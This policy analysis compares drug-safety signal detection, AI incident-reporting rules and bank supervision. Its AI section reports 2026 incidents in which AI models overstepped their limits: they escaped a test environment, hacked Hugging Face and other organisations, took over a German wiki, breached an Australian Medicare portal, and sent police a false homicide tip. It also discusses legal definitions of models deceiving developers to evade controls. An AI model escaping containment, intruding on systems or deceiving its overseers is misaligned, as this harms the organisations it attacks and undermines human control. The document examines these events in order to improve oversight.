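The rows do not track a single batch of reports. About a quarter of EMA's potential signals came from scientific journals, for example, and 21 of the committee's 60 assessments were still open at the end of the year. EMA closed 894 of its 1,201 potential signals without taking them further. That is a lot of work for 33 signals, but there is no obvious way to find them with less. The yearly number of potential signals has fallen steadily from 1,888 in 2020, though it is unclear from the totals alone whether this reflects better filters, fewer new problems or less searching. The trade publication Citeline reported that in the committee's first six years, from 2012, regulators assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes.

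In 2025, one case led to tighter restrictions on a vaccine and another to less monitoring of patients on an antipsychotic. The Commission started a referral after reports that elderly people had needed hospital treatment following a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. EMA temporarily barred people over 65 from receiving the vaccine, then lifted the bar in July and advised doctors to give the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant. In August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the vaccine's American licence. The other case concerned clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells. The committee reviewed new evidence on when that danger is greatest, and long-term patients can now have blood tests less often.

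Withdrawals are rare, although they include some of the field's best-known cases, such as the painkiller Vioxx and the French diabetes drug Mediator.

### The FDA's database and signals

The FDA follows much the same steps. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) and moved the data from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) into it. The name FAERS still appears in most of the research and in FDA descriptions of the drug data. The agency designed AEMS to replace separate systems for drugs, vaccines, medical devices, tobacco, food and other products. FDA staff previously processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases that cost around $37 million a year to run.

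Drugs and biological products account for about a third of that. Lakhan counted 2,081,379 such reports for 2025, compared with 2,359,318 for 2022, but the recent figures will probably rise as the agency processes late reports. Adding these reports to the European total would count many cases twice, because both databases include cases from abroad.

Every quarter the FDA publishes a list of potential signals. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes them as subjects of evaluation rather than established risks. The evaluation can end with no action, a label change, a special safety programme for prescribers, more data collection, or suspension or withdrawal of the drug. Dhodapkar and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2022) counted 603 potential signals on these lists from 2008 to 2019, a median of 48 a year. About three quarters of those the agency had resolved led to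 a label change.

### Reactions that nobody reports

This process begins with someone reporting a suspected side effect, which usually doesn't happen. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions.

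Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for underreporting, because estimates of the unreported share vary widely. If 6% of reactions lead to a report, each report represents about 17 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 6 to 50, and the other half of the studies fell outside that range.

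Under-reporting does not necessarily distort the PRR. If doctors failed to report 94% of the cases of each reaction to every drug, both shares in the ratio would stay the same. Detection would take longer, though, because it would take about 50 cases on average to produce the three reports that the screen requires.

Doctors report some reactions far more readily than others. In *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006) compared British hospital admissions with Yellow Card reports for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from zero to 130% of the number of admissions, depending on the reaction. Reports could outnumber admissions presumably because the two sources classified cases differently. Reporting was generally better for deaths.

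Later studies have found the same unevenness in reporting, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2022 review, describes an Australian hospital study in which 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report, compared with fewer than half of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The review also cites Canadian research on toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which the skin comes off in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

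Health professionals seem to under-report adverse drug reactions largely because of their own knowledge and attitudes, rather than because of the reporting forms. A 2009 review found this link to be strong, and *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update that review.

### Sentinel and the missing denominator

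Sentinel, which the FDA built after a 2007 reform of US drug law, does not depend on anyone suspecting that a drug caused harm. It uses records that insurers and health systems already create when a pharmacy dispenses a drug or a hospital bills for an admission. These organizations keep the records, and the FDA sends them its questions.

Each partner first copies its data into a common format, so that prescriptions and diagnoses look the same everywhere. To investigate the arthritis drug, FDA scientists would decide who counts as a new user, which diagnosis codes indicate liver failure, how long after a prescription to look for them, and which older drug to compare with the new one. A coordinating centre turns these choices into a computer program and sends it to the partners. They run it on their own machines and return totals, which the centre combines, so the FDA gets an answer about millions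 of people without holding their medical records.

Suppose the partners find 40 liver failures in 200,000 patient-years of use of the new drug, and 30 in 600,000 patient-years of use of the older one. The rates are 20 and 5 per 100,000 patient-years, so liver failure is four times as common with the new drug. The difference is 15 extra cases per 100,000 patient-years, a figure that no number of voluntary reports would have given regulators, and they can weigh it against the drug's benefits for arthritis.

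The blood thinner dabigatran shows the value of such data and some of the difficulty of using them. Soon after the drug launched in America in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A check in Sentinel's pilot version found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably been quicker to report a known problem when the drug was new. But the check did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older Americans adjusted for these differences and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more in the gut.

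Health records have other weaknesses, since billing codes can be wrong and the records can miss drugs bought without a prescription. The FDA also has to decide what to ask before it can send a query, so spontaneous reports remain useful for harms that nobody expected. Sentinel covered few safety signals in its early years. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked at 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015 and found a relevant Sentinel assessment for only four.

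### What companies must do themselves

Manufacturers do much of the monitoring, by law and at their own expense. In the EU, each company must have a named safety officer, called the qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who is responsible for its whole monitoring system. This person must live and work in the EU and always be available to regulators. The company also keeps a master file that describes the system, which inspectors can ask to see.

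A company usually writes a periodic safety report on a new medicine every six months for the first two years it is on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, unless regulators set another schedule. Each report reviews everything the company has learned about the medicine's benefits and risks, and includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it. The law therefore requires companies to provide the exposure data that the reporting database lacks, though the estimates are much rougher than Sentinel's counts.

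The company submits a risk management plan earlier, with its licence application. The plan lists the known and suspected risks and the groups of patients about whom too little is known, such as pregnant women. The plan also commits the company to studies that would fill the gaps and to measures that reduce the risks, such as a warning card for patients or regular blood tests. The company updates the plan as evidence accumulates, and PRAC reviews both the plans and the periodic reports.

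Companies are better at passing on reports than at finding signals in the regulators' database, EudraVigilance. According to EMA, they missed the legal deadline for between 3% and 20% of reports in 2025, depending on the type of report. In February 2018 the EU began a pilot in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances of their own. By the end of 2025 regulators had received 61 separate notifications from the pilot, considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies can also raise concerns in their periodic reports, so the pilot does not measure everything they find. The EU has ended the pilot and dropped the requirement to send such notifications.

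## Incident reports about AI models

An incident report is a notice that a product has caused or may have caused harm. Drug regulators accept these reports from anyone who suspects a side effect, but frontier AI laws rely much more on companies to file them. A model's provider must send the authority a report only if the event meets a legal definition. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems or misused their websites, and it is doubtful that most of these events met any of the definitions.

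### What providers have to report

The table compares the EU's rules with the three state laws. The Code of Practice's deadlines come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The state deadlines come from Fischer and Presta.

| Rules | Reportable incident | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | A malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
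| Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | As above | 2025, for providers that sign |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
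| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has already happened. It also refers to an AI system, meaning a finished product, although Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of models. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches partly fills these gaps. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidelines also treat such breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

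California's definition is narrower. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent did $900 million of damage to a cloud company and hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. Deception is the only one of the four categories that requires no actual harm. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

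The US government has published a much broader definition, but no federal law clearly requires companies to use it. The federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) define a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, and it excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The document's ten practices, all voluntary, include notifying the government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force has told developers they "must immediately disclose" incidents, and that a senior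 defence official is designing a disclosure process.

Products built on models have separate rules. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only those reports. The EU has since postponed its rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, so national authorities will probably wait another year for mandatory reports about those systems.

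### The Commission's template

The Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. It follows the Code, which asks for nine kinds of information. Seven go into the initial report:

- when the incident began and ended
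- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model
- the available evidence of the model's part in it
- what the provider has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The other two can follow later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

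In its first report, a provider only has to include what it knows and note what is missing. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that takes six months to resolve would produce about eight reports. The template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal finds surprising. Providers may report several similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest, and they must keep their records for at least five years.

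The Code's deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider that rarely checks its logs therefore gets more time than one that checks them every day. An authority could correct for this by asking for the dates when the event happened, when the provider noticed it and when the provider reported it.

### Seven incidents in 2026

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were behind the attack.

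Accounts conflict on how the EU learned of this. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* cites a Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had also hacked outside organisations, informed the Commission before the incidents became public. That article is weak evidence because it appeared on an anonymous website, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that OpenAI did notify the EU, so the dispute is mostly about timing. The accounts could both be true if OpenAI told the AI Office privately and nobody told Parliament.

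Whether OpenAI had to report the hack is also disputed. Fischer and Presta doubt that it meets the Act's definition, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. But the hack clearly fits the Code's cybersecurity category, and OpenAI has signed the Code.

The harder problem is that the incident happened during a test, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption covers this case. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. However, the European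 DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the hack was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems about right, because the next escape may involve only unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even unreleased models may fall under the Act. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Commission's current investigation, which may settle the question for Europe. According to GovAI, officials in California said the hack did not reach SB 53's threshold.

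In an earlier incident, in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. Outside researchers published this finding on 4 September. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story, quotes a Commission spokesman who said three days later that an incident report had arrived. The Belgian agency Belga reported the same. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesman's words seem the better evidence, but he did not say when the report arrived. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the event with the Act's definition and finds no category that clearly fits. Hennis sells compliance training, but the reasoning is easy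 to check. Nobody was hurt, and messages on a dormant wiki are hardly serious harm to property.

Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI probably did not have to file one if its account is correct, and even if the researchers are right, the incident may have been a near miss, which Article 55 does not require providers to report.

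An OpenAI agent also breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered the breach itself but waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. The Code's cybersecurity category might have required OpenAI to report the breach to the EU, but none of the rules in the table would have required it to notify the Australian government.

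Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. It is unclear who noticed first or when any authority learned of it. The uncertainties about harm and testing also apply here. The laboratory's involvement adds another, because the Act puts the duty to report on the provider even when another organization runs the test and holds the records.

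In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay. Hoefer also describes 20 incomplete visa applications that a model filed on a live State Department website between May and August. Anthropic itself reported these to the government. Both events look like control incidents under the federal guidance, but neither seems to meet the European or state definitions.

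The victim or outside researchers discovered three of these seven incidents, and the provider apparently discovered another three. The sample is small, and it is skewed because it would not include an incident that a provider found, reported and fixed quietly. Still, OpenAI presumably had records of what its agents did on DSEwiki for months before outsiders published their findings.

### What a useful report contains

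Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells several customers to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Engineers could do very little with a report that a named model gave dangerous advice, though most people would consider that an incident report. The right-hand column below uses act legal's list of what providers must send.

| Item | Why the authority needs it | In the Commission's template |
|---|---|---|
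| Model version | The provider may have updated the model since the event | The model, with no separate mention of its version |
| Settings | The pharmacy's instructions or filters may have caused the error | Partly, through the root cause analysis |
| Tools | The chatbot may have read the dose from a faulty database | Not listed separately |
| Logs | They record what the customer asked and what the model did | A description of the evidence |
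| Exposure data | They turn a count of errors into a rate | Not listed |
| Corrective action | The authority has to check that it works | Yes, both taken and planned |

Engineers who have the model's version, settings, tools and logs from an incident can rerun the conversation. Drug reviewers look for patients who fell ill again after restarting a medicine, which is good evidence but rare, because few doctors would restart it on purpose. Engineers can rerun a conversation a thousand times without hurting anyone. If a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose in 40 of 1,000 reruns, and in none after engineers disconnect its database, the database is probably the cause. If 1,000 reruns after the repair produce no errors, the failure rate in that conversation is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

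Agents are harder to rerun because websites change and other agents may have taken part. The joint federal guidance therefore asks developers to preserve evidence. According to Hoefer, its requests include tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of the agents' actions. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep, and it wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

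### Why exposure data matter

Suppose an authority receives 40 reports about a model in March and 60 in April, while monthly conversations with the model rise from 2 billion to 4 billion. The number of reports rises by half, but the rate falls from 20 to 15 per billion conversations. An official without the usage figures might investigate a model that is getting safer.

A single total can also hide differences between types of use. Suppose 20 million of the 2 billion conversations in March were long tasks in which the model worked as an agent, and 30 of the 40 incidents happened in those tasks. The rate is then 1,500 per billion for agent tasks and about 5 per billion for everything else. The rate for agent tasks is about 300 times as high, so the overall rate of 20 per billion is misleading for both groups. An authority therefore needs exposure data for each model version and main type of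 use.

To compare incident rates across providers, a regulator has to set a common unit of use. Conversations work reasonably well for chatbots, but one agent task can include thousands of actions, so the number of actions or hours of operation may be a better measure for agents.

Providers already collect much of this usage data, at least for billing. The Code's incident reports do not include it, so the AI Office would have to ask for it separately. Nobody has these figures for models that anyone can download.

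### Which drug-safety methods carry over

Waiting for reports to accumulate works worse for AI models than for medicines, because a provider may replace a model within months, while a medicine keeps the same active ingredient for decades. Suppose one version of a model stays in use for 13 weeks and causes one serious harm a week. If people report 6% of the harms, the median rate in studies of drug side effects, the authority can expect about 0.8 reports before the provider replaces that version. The authority could pool reports on successive versions, which is sensible if the versions share the cause of the fault but misleading if a single update caused it.

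Most patients know which pills they took, but people affected by an AI model may not know that one was involved. Philadelphia's police did not know that an AI model had sent them a tip, so they could hardly have reported it as an AI incident. Someone whose insurer rejects a claim on a model's advice may never learn that the insurer used one. The Commission has opened one channel for public complaints and another for whistleblowers, as 高 describes. The public channel depends on victims knowing that a model was involved, so whistleblowers may be the better source.

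Comparing a product's share of reports with the share for all other products would also be difficult. The comparison needs thousands of reports in standard terms about many products, but only a handful of companies make frontier models. AI lacks an accepted equivalent of the medical dictionary that drug regulators use, so one company may report "loss of control" where another would report "unexpected tool use" for the same behavior.

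AI providers often have nearly complete records of what their products did, which drug companies never have. After a first report, a provider can search its logs for every similar conversation and estimate how many go unreported. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 conversations, chosen at random from a billion, and find five with dangerous medical advice. The estimated total would be about 50,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16,000 to 117,000. If users had reported 50 of them, the reporting rate would be about 0.1%. Drug researchers need months of intensive searching in hospitals to produce a comparable figure.

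Random samples of conversations can't reliably measure very rare harms. If one conversation in 10 million helps somebody plan an attack, a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain none. Providers would then need software to pick out suspicious conversations, and any estimate of how often the harm occurs would depend on how many harmful conversations the software misses.

The FDA's Sentinel system may be the most useful precedent. An authority could send a query to every AI provider, and each would run it on its own logs and return only totals. This would protect users' privacy and show which products share a fault. But unlike Sentinel's insurers and hospitals, which do not make the drugs they are asked about, AI providers would be counting the failures of their own products, so the authority would need some way to check their answers.

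Logs have other gaps. Some business contracts forbid the provider to keep customers' data, and the provider has no logs from models that people download and run themselves. Even when the provider has logs, someone must review them to find incidents. A log can show that a chatbot recommended a double dose, but not whether the customer took it.

Drug companies' periodic safety reports would be easier to copy, and AI providers could include more accurate usage figures than most drug companies can. A named safety officer whom the regulator can reach at any time also seems worth copying, especially after the email to Australia's public inbox.

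### Near misses, confidentiality and shared databases

GovAI's first recommendation is to make near misses reportable. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they can reveal a recurring weakness before it hurts anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident and draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. The Code already requires providers to consider near misses when identifying risks. Hennis notes that a provider may also have to reassess its whole safety framework because of near misses. But the AI Office may see near-miss data only if they relate to a serious incident.

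The main objection to reporting near misses is that officials could have too many to review. Suppose five providers each find 100 near misses a month and an official needs four hours to review one. That is 2,000 hours of work a month, or about 13 full-time reviewers. These figures are invented, but the real workload could easily be greater, depending on how a near miss is defined. NIST, NSA and CISA include any event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Read broadly, that definition could cover every time a filter blocks an agent, which may happen thousands of times a day.

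It would be more practical to count a near miss only when luck or a last-minute human intervention prevented the harm, and to treat a successful safeguard as ordinary operation. Providers could send monthly totals by category, with full accounts of only the few most serious or unusual cases. Limiting these to five per provider would cut the 2,000 hours to 100. Drug regulators similarly use software to sort through more than a million reports and have staff examine about 1,200 potential signals.

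Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. They already have to track serious incidents and near misses under the Code, so most of the added expense is writing the reports. But engineers have little time to spare during an emergency, which is a good reason to keep the first report short.

Self-incrimination is more serious. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which Hoefer points out would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The US constitutional right against self-incrimination does not protect companies. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice, and a court could still use the facts in the report.

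Several proposals would give companies some legal protection in return for candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour for early, candid reports. But with such protection, a careless company could escape the consequences of a disaster by reporting it. A narrower rule could bar courts from using the report itself but still let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also deny protection to companies that reported late or caused serious harm.

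American pilots can confidentially report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, and NASA removes names before it shares the reports. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots. Anyone who read an anonymous account of agents taking over a German wiki in 2026 would know whose agents they were. Confidential reporting may work better for individual employees, or for near misses common to many companies.

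Companies already share some information privately with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says the details of how they use it are unclear. Regulators and victims gain little from this unless the companies also share information with them.

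A shared international database would help authorities that see only part of a problem. If OpenAI's report on Hugging Face had gone into one, Australian officials could have asked whether the same agents had visited their systems. The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and the Commission has said it wants its high-risk reporting rules to align with the OECD's framework where possible.

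The monitor shows why such a database needs staff to merge duplicate reports. It has at least two entries on the Hugging Face case, a week apart, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes one victim and no theft of customer data. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four more platforms and reports that data was removed. A reader who took these for separate incidents would count the same attack twice. EMA merges more than 100,000 sets of duplicate reports a year, and staff check the software's suggestions. An AI database would be much smaller, but it would need the same kind of staff. Providers would also need to put a common case number on every report about the same event, whichever government receives it.

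## How bank supervisors examine banks

Bank supervisors inspect banks on a schedule, without waiting for someone to report an incident. They inspect even banks that seem healthy, because a bank can make good profits for years while building up risks that could ruin it.

Prudential supervision aims to keep banks able to absorb losses and repay depositors. It mainly protects depositors, the fund that insures their deposits, and the households and businesses that rely on banks for loans and payments. Insured depositors have little reason to check how their bank invests, so supervisors do it for them. Banks must follow fixed rules, such as holding a minimum amount of capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Supervisors also judge matters that are hard to put in a rule, such as whether managers understand the risks they are taking.

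### Supervision without suspicion

An examination is a supervisor's inspection of a bank's records, risks and management. US examiners do not need evidence of wrongdoing to start one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, can also open a formal investigation, but only when its examination powers are not enough. According to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a manual for its staff, the agency usually does so when it needs sworn testimony or needs to subpoena documents from outside the bank.

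Bank supervisors examine each bank at least once every 12 to 18 months, mostly to find what could still go wrong. Investigators, by contrast, try to establish what happened and who was responsible, then close the case. Regular examinations are expensive because much of the work goes into banks that turn out to be fine, but examiners who know what a bank looks like in a normal year are more likely to notice when something changes. The AI Office can demand documents and test models, but the AI Act does not set a schedule for regular inspections.

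### A weakness in interest-rate risk

Marlow, an invented national bank, has $10 billion of assets, $9.2 billion of deposits and $800 million of capital. Like other US banks, it sends regulators a detailed balance sheet and income statement every quarter. Analysts notice that its holdings of long-term government bonds have grown from $1.5 billion to $4 billion in two years.

They then assess the risk. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, because new ones pay more. The loss is roughly the bond's duration (a measure in years of how long investors wait for its payments) multiplied by the rise in rates. If Marlow's bonds have a duration of 6 years and rates rise by 2 percentage points, the loss is about

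6 × 2% × $4 billion = $480 million

The loss would be 60% of the bank's capital. Marlow's balance sheet might not show it, because US accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. The bank would have to record the loss if depositors withdrew their money and it had to sell the bonds.

The lead examiner therefore plans the next examination around interest-rate risk and assigns two specialists to it. Before arriving, the specialists ask the bank for its risk model, its board minutes and its record of how depositors behaved when rates last rose.

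At Marlow, the examiners find that the bank's model predicts only $15 million a year in extra interest costs if rates rise by 2 points, because it assumes that nearly all depositors would accept the old rates. The bank's own records suggest that holders of about half the deposits would demand the full increase. That would cost $92 million a year, compared with a profit of $100 million last year. Higher rates would also raise income from some loans, but the treasurer cannot say by how much. The quarterly returns show the bonds, but the examiners need the model and the bank's internal records to learn that its managers have misjudged the risk.

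### The six parts of a CAMELS rating

US examiners summarise their judgement in a CAMELS rating, named after its six components. They rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and then give the bank an overall, or composite, rating on the same scale. The system covers more than 8,500 banks and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

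| Component | What examiners assess | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the bank has enough capital to absorb unexpected losses | 2 |
| Asset quality | How likely borrowers and bond issuers are to default, and whether the bank has set aside enough for that | 1 |
| Management | How well the board and managers identify and control risks | 3 |
| Earnings | The size, trend and sources of profits | 2 |
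| Liquidity | Whether the bank can meet its need for cash without heavy losses | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much changes in interest rates, exchange rates or prices could hurt earnings or capital | 3 |

Marlow's average is about 2.2, but examiners do not have to average the components. They could reasonably give Marlow a composite rating of 3, because a single weakness threatens most of its capital. US agencies published definitions of the ratings in May, when they proposed changes to CAMELS (Federal Register, 2026). A bank rated 3 needs more than normal supervision but is unlikely to fail. Failure is "a distinct possibility" at 4 and highly probable at 5. A bank with a poor rating can also lose the "well managed" status that lets it make some expansions without prior approval.

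Research cited in the proposal suggests that CAMELS ratings contain information that a bank's accounts do not, and have been more informative about failure than balance-sheet figures alone. The agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management component had the most influence on the composite rating. Banks have complained that management counts for too much.

### From a finding to an order

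A supervisory finding is a formal notice from examiners that a bank must correct a weakness. The OCC calls it a "matter requiring attention". Under OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), each finding covers one concern and has five parts, which for Marlow might look like this:

| Part | Marlow's finding |
|---|---|
| Concern | The bank does not adequately measure or control its interest-rate risk |
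| Cause | Nobody compared the model's assumptions with depositors' past behaviour |
| Consequence | A 2-point rise in rates could cost $92 million a year in extra interest and reduce the bonds' value by $480 million |
| Corrective action | Test the assumptions against past data and bring the risk within a limit set by the board |
| Commitment | The treasurer will correct the model by June, and the finance director will reduce the risk by December |

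The examiners must state what the bank has to fix but may not prescribe in detail how to fix it. Marlow could sell bonds, raise capital or buy contracts that pay out when rates rise. If its managers cannot commit to a plan during the examination, they have 30 days after receiving the finding to do so.

Examiners then normally check progress every quarter. Before closing the finding, they must determine that the bank has made the correction and that it works. If they rate the bank's internal auditors as satisfactory, they must rely substantially on any checks those auditors have already made. They are also not allowed to keep the finding open to see whether the improvement lasts. Instead, the OCC intends to hold the bank to account if the problem returns. Closing findings quickly frees examiners for other work and keeps old problems off the board's agenda. But a bank can pass the check in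 December and exceed its limit again by March, when examiners are watching it less closely.

If Marlow misses its deadlines, the OCC can move to a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that it does not normally publish. The next stage is usually a cease-and-desist order, which is public. A court can enforce the order, and the OCC can fine a bank for violating it. The OCC aims to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the work that revealed the need for one. It can skip stages, and it escalates faster for large or complex banks.

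The OCC can justify a finding more easily than an order. Marlow's weakness supports a finding if it "could reasonably be expected" to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions. To order the bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", the OCC generally has to show that such harm is likely or has already happened. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, declined to express "likely" as a percentage and confirmed that failing to correct a finding is not by itself an unsafe practice. Marlow's lawyers could therefore argue that a 2-point rise is possible but not likely.

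Some commenters on the rule objected that supervisors would often act too late if they had to wait until harm was likely, and that the standard would not cover rare but very damaging events. The agencies replied that examiners can issue a finding much earlier, and gave the example of a bank whose vulnerability to rising interest rates could have justified one in 2022. This answers the first objection better than the second, because supervisors may still struggle to compel a bank that ignores a finding about a rare event. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it had to show that a catastrophe was likely before it could act.

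### Teams that stay with one bank

The OCC keeps the largest banks under "continuous supervision", in which a team examines one part of the bank after another throughout the year, sends the bank a letter about each and combines the results in an annual report. Some examiners have long had desks inside these banks. They can attend risk meetings, read internal reports as they appear and ask a trader to explain an unusual position the same day.

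Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss important information. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complicated credit trades, although the OCC had about 65 examiners on site. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had omitted important data about the trading unit from its reports to the agency.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where it operates, who contribute local knowledge. The ECB coordinator who leads the team generally comes from a different country than the bank. Separate inspection teams do most of the on-site work, so people other than the bank's regular supervisors also see its records.

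### Does closer supervision reduce risk?

It is hard to measure whether supervision makes banks safer, because supervisors concentrate on large, complex and risky ones. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision look harmful, much as doctors could look harmful because the people who see them most tend to be sicker.

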